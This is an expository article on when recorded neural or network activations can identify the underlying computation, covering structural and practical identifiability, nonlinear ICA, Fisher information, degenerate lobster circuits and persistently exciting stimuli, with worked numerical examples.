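# How stimulus design and measurement noise determine whether a computation can be identified from recorded activations

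## What it means to identify a computation from recordings

Neuroscientists record the electrical activity of neurons, and researchers who study artificial neural networks record the numbers that a network's units produce. Both groups often want to know which computation produced this activity, meaning what quantities the system tracks and what rule it uses to update them. Whether recordings can answer this question depends on the inputs the experimenter chose, the noise and gaps in the recordings, and which other computations could have produced the same data.

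### Activations, latent variables and encoding

An activation is the recorded activity of one neuron or of one unit in an artificial network. A stimulus, or input, is whatever the experimenter presents to the system, such as an image, a time-varying signal or a prompt. The computation usually concerns latent variables, which are quantities that researchers assume the system represents but must infer from many activations together. *How the Brain Might Work* (Pitkow and Angelaki, 2017) gives the example of a person reaching for a mug. The eyes receive only reflected light, so the brain has to estimate the mug's three-dimensional shape, and a scientist who records from that brain has to infer the estimate from the activity of many neurons.

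Encoding is the mapping from latent variables to activations. In its simplest form each activation is a weighted sum of the latent variables:

r = R x + c + η

Here x is the list of latent variables, r the list of activations, R a table of weights, c a constant offset and η noise. *Inferring Inference* (Raju, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two features that such a code can have. Many neurons may carry information about one variable (a population code), and one neuron may carry information about many variables (mixed selectivity). Suppose two neurons have activations r₁ = x₁ + x₂ and r₂ = x₁ − x₂. If r₁ is 5, x₁ might be 5 with x₂ at 0, or 1 with x₂ at 4. Neither activation alone determines x₁, but their average equals x₁.

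Real neural codes are spread across many neurons in this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings from prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be read from the population after analysts excluded the individually selective neurons. This spread is partly due to redundancy. Pitkow and Angelaki point out that sensory signals engage many times more neurons than there are sensory receptors, so the extra neurons can at best carry the same limited information in new forms.

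Randomness enters a recording in two places. Measurement noise is error that the recording adds, and it does not affect what the system does next. Process noise arises inside the system and affects its later states.

### Canonical computations

A canonical computation is one operation that a system applies repeatedly, in the same form, to many variables or in many places. Divisive normalization is a well-documented example. Carandini and Heeger (2011), in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation*, reviewed evidence for it that runs from the fruit fly's sense of smell to the visual cortex of primates. Each neuron j has a drive Dⱼ, the input that excites it, and normalization divides this drive by the pooled drive of a group of neurons:

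Rⱼ = γ Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

The constant γ sets the overall responsiveness, σ controls how quickly the response saturates, and n is an exponent. If γ = 100, σ = 10 and n = 1, a neuron with a drive of 10 in an otherwise silent pool has a response of 100 × 10 / (10 + 10) = 50. If a second stimulus leaves this neuron's drive unchanged but gives its neighbours a total drive of 30, the response falls to 100 × 10 / (10 + 10 + 30) = 20. Experimenters see this kind of suppression in the fly when they add an odour that does not excite the neuron under study, and in the primary visual cortex (V1) when they lay a grating of an ineffective orientation over an effective one.

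The formula describes what the neurons compute but not how. Inhibition through the transmitter GABA helps to explain the division in the fly but seems to have little or no role in essential parts of it in mammalian V1. The dividing signal could also come from before the normalization stage or feed back from after it, and Carandini and Heeger note that researchers generally cannot tell which from responses alone. A researcher can therefore identify normalization without knowing the circuit. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* accordingly treats normalization as a computational-level description that various mechanisms can implement.

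Other canonical computations may operate on latent variables rather than on single neurons. In message passing, a graph links the variables that depend on each other directly, and every variable updates its neighbours by one shared rule. Google's PageRank works like this: each web page passes on an estimate of importance along its links, and many repetitions of that local step produce a ranking of all the pages. Pitkow and Angelaki proposed that the brain does something similar with probabilities. On their account, overlapping patterns of population activity encode estimates of latent variables together with the uncertainty about them, and recurrent connections between neurons carry out the message passing. Raju and colleagues write one step of it as follows, with addition as the simplest way to combine the messages:

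message from j to i = M(xⱼ, xᵢ, Jᵢⱼ)

new xᵢ = U(xᵢ, vᵢ, sum of the messages to i)

Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j, and vᵢ is the external input to i. Strengths differ from link to link, but the functions M and U are the same everywhere. Belief propagation and mean-field inference, two standard algorithms for approximate reasoning with probabilities, correspond to different choices of M and U, so identifying the algorithm means recovering these functions. Whether real brains work this way is an open empirical question. Raju and colleagues have recovered such an algorithm from a simulated brain, as a later section discusses.

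A shared rule is easier to identify than a separate rule for each connection, because every connection provides evidence about the same few numbers. Suppose ten variables all influence one another and each rule takes five coefficients to describe. Separate rules for the 90 directed connections require 450 coefficients. A shared rule requires 50, five for the rule itself and one for the strength of each of the 45 pairs. Separate rules also make errors easier to miss. Raju and colleagues warn that arbitrarily complex message functions, such as look-up tables, could fit the recorded data even on the wrong graph, and that the mistaken interactions would then fail on new data.

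The assumption that normalization has the same form across neural populations may not hold exactly. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports clear differences in the scale, tuning and timing of normalization within V1, with timing differing between layers 2/3 and layer 4B. "The same form" then has to mean the same formula with different constants, and an analysis that fits one set of constants to all layers may describe none of them well.

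### Decoding, predicting and identifying

Researchers make three kinds of claim about recorded activity, and they easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that researchers can decode a variable, meaning that a predictor trained to recover it from the activations succeeds on new data. (Work on language models calls such a predictor a probe.) Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain that a decoder given one photograph of a cat and one of a dog should succeed even on activity from the retina, because two different images evoke different responses there. The decoder can therefore succeed without distinguishing cats from dogs in general. A claim about cats and dogs requires a test on other cats and other dogs, and a stimulus set without a confound, which is a feature that varies together with the feature of interest.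 If every cat sits on a sofa and every dog stands on grass, the decoder may be using the background.

Even clean decoding shows only that the information is present. In the words of Kriegeskorte and Douglas, it reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation". *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) points out that saying a brain region represents the content adds a functional claim, that the information serves to inform the regions that receive the signals. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized the object.

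Predicting the activity is more demanding. An encoding model predicts the activations from the stimulus, and researchers compare its score with the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach on noisy data. A high score alone is not enough to identify the mechanism. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated data in which activity depended on past inputs. When the input changed slowly, a model given only the present input still predicted the activity, because the present and past inputs were nearly the same. Only a direct comparison on held-out data exposed the mistake, because a model with the correct delay predicted the activity better.

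The model with the best prediction score need not provide the best explanation. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a compact normalization model to the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images. It outperformed several simpler models and came closer to the performance of deep convolutional networks, though it did not match them. However, its fitted constants show directly which features divide which others, while a deep network's parameters do not. A correct model can even predict badly if part of its input is missing. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested a model that reflected the true circuit of a simulated zebrafish. The prediction error fell to the limit of the computer's numerical precision only when the model received the sensory input as well as the past activity.

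Identifying a computation means showing that no other candidate predicts the same data, except candidates one has agreed to count as equivalent. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two candidates, a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feed-forward chain. At a chosen delay, the two have identical input–output behaviour, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. Recordings from a single interior unit, however, favour the true network at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

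### Structural and practical identifiability

The failure in that example would occur even without noise. Researchers who model biological systems distinguish structural from practical identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data from a given experiment would determine its parameters. It is practically identifiable if the noisy, limited data actually available determine them to a useful precision. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) state in *Think before you fit* that identifiability requires different parameter values to lead to different probability distributions for the observations. They call a model "unidentifiable for this experiment" when two values lead to the same distribution. Another experiment on the same system may still distinguish those values.

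A system with a single variable is enough to see this. Let

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u

where u is the input, b is how strongly the input drives the system and a is the fraction of the current state that persists into the next step. Hold u constant. With a between 0 and 1, x settles at the value where x = a x + b u, which is

x = b u / (1 − a)

A fast system with a = 0.5 and b = 1 loses half of its state at every step, while a slow one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 accumulates a weak input over dozens of steps. These are different computations, but both systems settle at 2u, as does every system with b = 2(1 − a). An experimenter who always waits for x to settle can therefore decode the input perfectly (it is x/2) and perfectly predict the settled activity for any constant input, but cannot determine a and b. Repeating the measurements or changing the strength of the constant input will not help.

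A degeneracy is a change of parameters that leaves a model's predictions the same, or nearly the same. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) recommends looking for one by fixing a parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and checking how the quality of the fit changes. Here, b can compensate for any value of a between 0 and 1, so the quality of the fit stays the same across that range.

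Starting the recording earlier, while the system is still at rest, removes the problem without changing the system or its input from the first step onward. With x(0) = 0, the first step gives x(1) = b u, which is u in the fast system and 0.2u in the slow one. The second step gives x(2) = (1 + a) b u, which is 1.5u in the fast system and 0.38u in the slow one. The first value gives b, and dividing the second value by the first gives 1 + a.

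Measurement noise can still make the two systems hard to tell apart. Suppose u = 1 and the noise on each reading has a standard deviation of 2. The systems differ by 0.8 at the first step, which is hard to detect in a single trial. If the noise is independent from trial to trial, the average of 100 trials has a standard error of 0.2, a quarter of the difference, and that is usually enough. More similar systems require far more trials. A system with a = 0.52 and b = 0.96 also settles at 2u, but it differs from the fast system by only 0.04 at the first step, so the same certainty takes 40,000 trials.

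More data of the same kind therefore resolve practical unidentifiability but not structural unidentifiability, and *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) makes the same distinction. For practical identifiability, Wieland and colleagues require finite confidence intervals for all the estimated parameters, while Preston and colleagues require acceptably small uncertainty. The second standard is better for telling computations apart, because a finite interval for the parameter *a* that runs from 0.4 to 0.95 includes both the fast system and the slow one.

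### The questions in order

An experimenter should address the following questions in order, because if the candidate computations predict the same data in an experiment, running more trials cannot distinguish them.

1. Which computations are the rivals, and which differences between them would leave every possible recording unchanged?
2. Would the planned inputs make the rivals predict different activations if the data were perfect? For a dynamical system this calls for persistent excitation, an input that varies enough over time to reveal all the parameters.
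3. Is the predicted difference large enough to see, given the noise, the number of trials and the neurons or units that the recording misses?
4. If it is not, would another stimulus enlarge it, or does the experiment need a perturbation, a direct change to the system's internal activity?
5. Does the planned analysis find the right answer when the answer is known? A recovery test checks this by simulating data from a known model and running the analysis on them.

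## Stating the rival computations and what no recording can separate

To compare rival computations, an experimenter has to specify each one completely enough to predict a recording. This means specifying the latent variables, the rule that updates them, how the input reaches them, the encoding, the noise model, and which parameters are fitted. Two candidates with different equations may still predict identical data, because a difference in one part of the model can compensate for a difference in another.

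Bayesian models of perception explain a person's judgements by what the person expects (the prior), how reliable the senses are (the likelihood) and which errors the person tries hardest to avoid (the loss function). If people underestimate time intervals, they may expect short intervals, or they may mind overestimates more than underestimates. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that several combinations of these elements can produce indistinguishable behaviour. Because they had written down which elements can compensate for one another, they could work out which designs of an interval-estimation task better distinguish these combinations.

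### Changes of coordinates in a linear system

In linear systems, algebra gives the compensating changes exactly. Let

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

where x is the list of latent variables, u the input and y the list of activations. A contains the influences of the latent variables on one another, B the effect of the input on them, and C the encoding. Now choose any invertible matrix T and define new latent variables x′ = T x. Substituting x = T⁻¹x′ into both equations gives

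x′(t+1) = T A T⁻¹ x′(t) + T B u(t)

y(t) = C T⁻¹ x′(t)

The matrices TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ define another linear model that produces the same activations for every input at every time step. Recording more neurons does not help distinguish the two models, because each extra neuron only adds a row to C.

A small example shows how different the two descriptions can look. Suppose two latent variables do not interact, and one neuron's activation is their sum:

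x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

Define x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = x₂. The same system becomes

x₁′(t+1) = 0.9 x₁′(t) − 0.4 x₂′(t) + 2u(t)

x₂′(t+1) = 0.5 x₂′(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x₁′(t)

If both forms start at rest and receive a single input of 1, both produce the outputs 2, 1.4 and 1.06 over the next three steps. In the original coordinates, the neuron adds two separate memories. In the new coordinates, one variable inhibits the other, and the neuron reflects only the inhibited one. A researcher who fitted the new form might report an inhibitory connection of strength 0.4, and no recording of y could contradict it.

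The eigenvalues of A, the factors by which the system's natural patterns of activity grow or shrink at each step, are 0.9 and 0.5 in both descriptions, so the system has one slow and one fast timescale in either. The input–output behaviour is also the same, because the response k + 1 steps after a brief input is C Aᵏ B, and in the transformed model every T cancels against a T⁻¹. The individual axes and connections change. A standard result in linear systems theory shows that two such models with the same input–output behaviour and no superfluous latent variables are always related by some T, so there are no other ambiguities.

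Knowing the encoding removes the ambiguity. If each latent variable is one recorded unit, C is the identity matrix, and the only T that leaves C unchanged is the identity. A researcher who records every unit of an artificial network and treats the units as the variables therefore avoids the problem. It arises when the variables are patterns spread across many units. Raju and colleagues encountered it in their simulated brain, where the fitted latent variables could be a linear transformation of the true ones because the fitted encoding compensated for the transformation. They resolved it by assuming that the latent variables have upper and lower limits.

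Limits help because they make the distribution of the latent variables non-Gaussian. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the underlying result. Two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. If the two variables are instead independent and spread evenly between limits, the points form a square, whose edges show where the axes are. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such non-Gaussian shapes to recover the axes of a linear mixture, up to the order, sign and scale of the variables.

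### Nonlinear encodings

This remedy fails if the encoding can be any nonlinear function. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, give a construction that takes four steps:

1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, a number between 0 and 1.
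2. Convert each percentile to the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian variables by any angle.
4. Reverse the first two steps, so that each new variable has the original distribution.

Two independent latent variables are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and on one trial their values are 0.9 and 0.5. Converting these to standard Gaussian values gives 1.28 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. Across trials, the new variables are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, but each depends on both of the old ones. An encoding that takes the new variables, undoes these steps and then applies the original encoding predicts exactly the same activations.

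Another theorem from Hyvarinen and Pajunen implies that an analyst could count any single recorded activation as one of the independent latent variables, a conclusion that Khemakhem and colleagues call absurd. An analyst therefore cannot determine which variables a population of neurons represents from independence alone.

Researchers can make the latent variables identifiable in two ways. The first is to restrict the encoding. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that suitable assumptions about the mixing process alone are enough to recover the latent variables, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. The second is to use an auxiliary variable, an additional observed quantity that changes the distribution of the latent variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) presents the general form of this approach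 and notes that the auxiliary variable in a time series can be the history or the time index. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) also lists the experimental condition, which matters most here because the experimenter controls it.

Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem requires nk + 1 distinct conditions for this, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of statistics of each variable's distribution that the conditions change. It assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another within each condition. The value of k is 1 if only the variance changes, and 2 if the mean and variance of a Gaussian variable both change. Ten Gaussian latent variables with changing means and variances therefore need at least 21 conditions.

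Subtracting the log probability of an activation pattern in a reference condition from its log probability in another condition gives one linear equation in the nk statistics of the latent variables. The encoding contributes the same term in both conditions, so it cancels. Solving for nk unknowns takes nk such equations, each from a different condition, so with the reference nk + 1 conditions are needed.

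The conditions must also differ from the first in linearly independent ways. Take two Gaussian latent variables with a mean of zero whose variances change across conditions, so that n = 2, k = 1 and three conditions are necessary. The requirement applies to their precisions (1 divided by the variance). If the precisions are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), the differences from the first condition are (1, 3) and (2, 8). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the equations have a unique solution. If the precisions are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the differences are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the requirement fails because the second is twice the first. The two variables then have equal variances in every condition, so the cloud of points is always round, and rotating the variables leaves their distribution unchanged and cannot be detected.

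Meeting the requirement determines the statistics of the latent variables up to a linear mixture. In most cases, further mild assumptions remove the mixture, leaving only the order of the variables and the scale of each undetermined. But Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the mixture remains if the latent variables are Gaussian and the stimuli change only their means. The axes are then undetermined, however many stimuli the experiment uses.

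In simulations with five latent variables and 40 conditions of 1,000 samples each, Khemakhem and colleagues' method recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. Three similar methods that ignored the condition failed. In a test relevant to decoding, the researchers also examined time-contrastive learning, an earlier method that trains a network to classify which segment of a time series each sample comes from, in the hope that it will also learn to separate the latent variables. They built data in which one variable was enough to reveal the segment, and the network learned to classify accurately without separating the variables.

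Recordings may violate the theorem's assumptions. The encoding must stay the same across conditions, which rules out neurons that adapt to each new condition, and two different latent states must never produce the same noise-free activity. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published paper that the result extended to discrete data, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, although their simulations suggest that recovery is possible. The theorem therefore does not yet cover spike counts, which are discrete and among the most common kinds of neural data.

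### Finding degeneracies with the Fisher information matrix

Algebra of this kind is not available for most models. A numerical method can still find the degeneracies near one chosen set of parameter values. It asks how much each prediction changes when each parameter changes slightly. Let yₘ be the model's noise-free prediction for reading m, θᵢ its parameters, and σ the standard deviation of independent Gaussian noise on every reading. The Fisher information matrix F then has the entries

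Fᵢⱼ = (1/σ²) Σₘ (∂yₘ/∂θᵢ)(∂yₘ/∂θⱼ)

Each eigenvector of F is a direction in parameter space, meaning a combination of parameter changes. A small step of length s in that direction changes the predictions by a total squared amount of s² times the eigenvalue, in units of the noise variance. If the eigenvalue is zero, the predictions do not change to first order, and if it is close to zero, they change too little to see above the noise. An unbiased estimate has a standard error of at least 1/√(eigenvalue) in that direction, so the data barely constrain a combination of parameters whose eigenvalue is near zero.

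The one-variable system from the introduction, x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u, illustrates this with two parameters. At a = 0.5, b = 1 and u = 1, the derivative of its settled value, b u/(1 − a), with respect to a is b/(1 − a)² = 4, and with respect to b it is 1/(1 − a) = 2. For σ = 1, one settled reading gives

F = [16 8; 8 4]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The eigenvalues are 20 and 0. The eigenvector for the zero is (1, −2), so raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.2 leaves the settled value unchanged. This is the direction of the line b = 2(1 − a) found earlier.

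Adding a reading of the first step, x(1) = b, whose derivatives are 0 and 1, changes the matrix to [16 8; 8 5] and raises its smaller eigenvalue to 0.79. The table shows that the timing of the additional reading matters a great deal. Its last column gives the number of repetitions needed to reduce the standard error in the weak direction to 0.05.

| Readings | Smaller eigenvalue | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
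| Settled value only | 0 | No number is enough |
| Settled value and step 10 | 0.00015 | 2.6 million |
| Settled value and step 5 | 0.046 | 8,800 |
| Settled value and step 1 | 0.79 | 500 |

By step 10 the system has almost settled, so a reading taken then adds little information beyond the settled value. The parameters are structurally identifiable in all three experiments with two readings, but practically identifiable in perhaps two of them.

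Raju and colleagues applied a closely related test to their simulated brain. They computed the curvature of the prediction error at the true parameters, which is proportional to F when the noise is Gaussian. They found several directions with very small eigenvalues, including one in which changes to the couplings largely offset changes to the message function.

The method's eigenvalues depend on the units of the parameters, so a researcher should first express the parameters on comparable scales. The method is also local, so it cannot detect a second solution far from the chosen values, such as the one that results from swapping two identical units. A zero eigenvalue shows only that the predictions are flat to first order along that direction. The refitting procedure that Wieland and colleagues recommend can check whether they stay flat farther along it.

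### Degeneracies of the model and of the experiment

The derivatives in F depend on the input, so the eigenvalues do too. A zero eigenvalue can come from the model, in which case it persists under every input, or only from the experiment. Suppose that in the system above the neuron's activation is c x, where the weight c is unknown. Doubling b and halving c leaves every activation unchanged for every input, so the resulting zero eigenvalue comes from the model. The trade-off between a and b came from the experiment, since an earlier reading removed it.

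An input of zero is the extreme case. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, consider systems with two stable states that follow

dx = (−a x³ + c x + d + b u) dt + noise

The input gain b appears only where it multiplies u. In a passive recording, u = 0, so the derivative of every prediction with respect to b is zero, and systems that differ only in gain behave identically. They would respond differently to stimulation, and a clinician planning to stimulate a brain needs to know that response. The same model can be identifiable with some inputs and not with others, which researchers call input-dependent structural identifiability. García Alanis and colleagues cite earlier work behind this point, including a 2019 paper by Villaverde and colleagues.

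Their own simulations suggest that the input itself matters more than the wider range of states it produces. Networks that learned from driven systems predicted the flow of new systems better than networks that learned from passive ones. Driving the systems reduced the error 1.94-fold compared with covering more states alone, in all five runs. But the networks learned from exact flow values, so the result does not show how large the benefit would be in noisy recordings.

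Because F depends on the stimuli, an experimenter can also choose stimuli to increase it. *Adaptive Stimulus Design for Dynamic Recurrent Neural Network Models* did this for a simulated network of one excitatory and one inhibitory unit, with only the excitatory unit's spikes available. It built each stimulus from sine waves and adjusted the waves to maximize a score based on F.

### Different networks with similar responses

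Networks with many units have degeneracies that are harder to see. DiMattina and Zhang (2010) studied networks whose parameters can change continuously without changing their responses. A simple case is a hidden unit with input weight v and output weight w that raises its weighted input to a power n and contributes w (v s)ⁿ to the output for a positive stimulus s. Multiplying v by 2 and dividing w by 2ⁿ leaves this contribution unchanged for every positive s, so the degeneracy comes from the model rather than from the choice of stimuli.

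A saturating unit, by contrast, might contribute w tanh(v s) for a stimulus s, where tanh is nearly linear for small values and levels off at 1. A strong stimulus separates w from v, while a weak one reveals little more than their product. A stimulus of 0.1 evokes a response of 0.0997 when w = 1 and v = 1, and 0.0999 when w = 2 and v = 0.5, a difference that realistic noise would hide. A stimulus of 3 evokes 0.995 in the first case and 1.81 in the second. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* calls such trade-offs between parameters "continuous parameter confounding" and reports a simulated network in which optimally designed stimuli reliably recovered the correct parameters. White noise, a standard choice in sensory experiments, makes such networks much harder to recover.

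The best-known biological example comes from the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that generates the pyloric rhythm. In this rhythm, three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a circuit's properties must be set to produce it. They built a model with three neurons and seven synapses. Each neuron came in five or six versions, and each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance). They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

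About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, all 15 features lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the entire range of tested strengths. The exception was the synapse from the LP to the PY neuron, which is weak in real lobsters and exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the matching circuits.

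The criterion for matching circuits was broad, since a cycle could last anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked three of the matching circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and searched for others that differed from them by less than 10 percent in every feature. They found 534, 633 and 207, and most synapses still varied over the full range, so the broad criterion does not explain the degeneracy. The circuits are still similar rather than equivalent. The comparison used 15 summary features instead of the full voltage traces and covered one operating state of the circuit, so some of the degeneracy may come from what the experiment measured. Chemicals called neuromodulators make the same circuit produce other rhythms, and Prinz and colleagues note that requiring the models to work under those conditions too might narrow the set.

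Researchers disagree about whether real lobsters differ as much as the models do. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the conductances of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals, and Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, describe evidence that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to maintain a target level of activity. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, dispute the inference from models to animals and question whether databases of simulated circuits can settle the question. The dispute matters less for identification, because even if all lobsters had the same circuit, a researcher with only the 15 features could not tell which of the 452,516 it was.

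### Whether the equivalence class is enough

One response to these results is that only the equivalence class matters, because choosing between two descriptions that agree on every possible observation is just a choice of notation. The opposing response is that neuroscientists want the mechanism so they can predict the effects of a drug, a lesion or a mutation, which a set of 452,516 circuits does not determine.

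The two views are right about different cases, and the first is right about a pure change of coordinates. Even perturbing the system does not fix the axes by itself, because a perturbation is another input with its own column in B, and T transforms that column along with the others. Fixing the axes requires independent knowledge, for example that the perturbation affects a single latent variable. Raju and colleagues mention a case that matters for canonical computations: combining independent evidence means multiplying probabilities or, equivalently, adding their logarithms. If the encoding is unrestricted, the question of whether a brain multiplies or adds has no answer. It has one if the researcher assumes that activations are a linear function of the represented variables. Probabilities and their logarithms are not linear functions of each other, so this assumption separates the two computations,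 but the answer is only as reliable as the assumption.

For the lobster circuits, the second view is correct. Each synapse has a definite strength, and blocking a strong synapse can alter a rhythm that would survive the loss of a weak one. These circuits are equivalent only under the measurements made so far, and a new measurement can tell them apart. The same is true of artificial networks, where several circuits can fit the same behaviour.

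When writing down the candidates, a researcher should ask whether any feasible input, recording or intervention would make the predictions differ for each pair that the planned recording cannot separate. If so, the two candidates are still rivals and the experiment needs changing. Otherwise, the researcher should claim only what the two share. In the two-variable example, that means reporting timescales set by 0.9 and 0.5 and leaving out the inhibitory connection.

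## Choosing inputs that exercise the computation

How well an experiment separates rival computations depends on how its stimuli vary over time, how many dimensions they vary in and how strong they are.

### Variation over time

In the one-variable system x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u, the settled response to a constant input could not determine a and b. Systems with more latent variables need more varied inputs, and persistent excitation measures how varied an input is. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, which comes from a 2005 paper by Willems and colleagues. The definition arranges K copies of the input sequence in rows, each shifted one step from the row above, and keeps only the columns that every row fills. The input is persistently exciting of order K if these rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is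 a weighted sum of the others.

Five time steps are enough to compare three kinds of input, with semicolons separating the rows:

- The constant input 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives [1 1 1 1; 1 1 1 1]. The two rows are identical, so the order is 1.
- A sinusoid with a cycle of four steps has the values 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 and gives [0 1 0; 1 0 −1; 0 −1 0]. The first two rows are independent, but the third is the first multiplied by −1, so the order is 2.
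- Five random values, 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, give [0.3 −1.2 0.8; −1.2 0.8 0.5; 0.8 0.5 −0.4]. The determinant is about −1.07. Because it is not zero, all three rows are independent and the order is 3.

Changing the sinusoid's frequency does not raise its order. Every sinusoid satisfies u(t+2) = 2 cos(ω) u(t+1) − u(t), where ω is the angle it advances per step, so the third row always depends on the first two. For a single input of T steps, *A note on input signal generators* (2026) gives the highest possible order as (T + 1)/2, rounded down. Independent Gaussian draws reach this limit with probability 1.

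The order matters because it limits how many independent equations the recording provides. Suppose a system has n latent variables and one input, and a researcher can read all the latent variables. Each update equation has n + 1 unknown coefficients, one for each latent variable and one for the input. Finding them takes n + 1 time steps at which the lists of latent variable and input values are linearly independent. Once the system has settled, a constant input produces the same list at every step and so provides one independent equation. A sinusoidal input makes every latent variable oscillate at the input's frequency, so each list is a mixture of one sine pattern and one cosine pattern, which provides two independent equations. That is enough for a system with one latent variable, but a system with two needs three equations.

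An input of order n + 1 provides all the equations if the system is controllable, meaning that inputs can bring it to any state. According to *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2026), this order takes at least nm + n + m time steps with m inputs. A system with ten latent variables therefore needs at least 21 steps with one input and 43 with three.

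*A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) proves a converse result, that an input that is not persistently exciting enough will fail for some controllable system. The same input may still work for others. In the earlier example, a constant input determined a and b when the recording began with the system at rest, because x changed over the first steps while u stayed the same. An experimenter who knows that the system starts far from its settled state can sometimes use a simpler input.

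The order also does not account for noise. A sinusoid with a cycle of 100 steps has order 2, but its neighbouring values are nearly equal, so the two rows are almost identical. The part in which they differ has about a thousandth of the variance of the part they share. An analyst needs that small part to separate the effect of the present input from that of the previous one, so a slow sinusoid may identify the system in theory but fail with modest noise.

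An unvaried input can be misleading in studies of human learning. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (Kostanian and Beklaryan, 2026) describes a model in which practice raises a person's mastery of a topic and forgetting lowers it. Under steady practice, mastery settles at g/(g + Λ), where g is the rate of gain and Λ the rate of forgetting. Doubling both rates leaves this value unchanged, much as b could compensate for a. A rest period removes the ambiguity, because mastery then falls at the rate Λ alone. Kostanian and Beklaryan proved that, for two topics, a schedule with rest periods and separate practice of each topic determines all the parameters. In simulations with such schedules, they recovered the parameters to machine precision.

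Ordinary educational records do not contain such schedules. When Kostanian and Beklaryan fitted the model to these records, the estimated forgetting rates had a correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty. But the correlation remained when they shuffled the order of the answers, even though shuffling destroys the information about forgetting. A model with one forgetting rate for all topics also predicted the answers equally well.

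### What one experiment can reach

The guarantee for persistently exciting inputs requires a controllable system, and sparse networks are often not controllable. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) shows what an experiment can still identify in that case. In the notation of the previous section, the initial state x(0) and the input weights B determine where activity can begin, and repeated multiplication by A determines where it can spread. The linear combinations of x(0), B, Ax(0), AB and so on, up to the power n − 1 of A, form the "visible subspace". The state never leaves this subspace, so the recording determines how A acts inside it but not elsewhere.

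Two units with the same dynamics and the same input are a simple case:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + u(t)

If both start at rest, they have equal activations at every step. The following system therefore fits the recording just as well:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)

In the first system each unit retains half of its own activity, and in the second each unit excites the other. The visible subspace is the line x₁ = x₂, and no input moves the state off it, so the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients in each equation. If the experiment instead starts with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and no input, the first system goes to (0.5, 0) and the second to (0, 0.5).

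If the visible subspace has k dimensions, n(n − k) numbers in A remain undetermined (two in this example). Ulusarslan and colleagues proved that an input of order k + 1 is enough to learn everything about A that can be learned from that subspace. Beyond that, a longer or more random input only averages out noise. Learning more about A requires a different initial state or an input that enters the system elsewhere.

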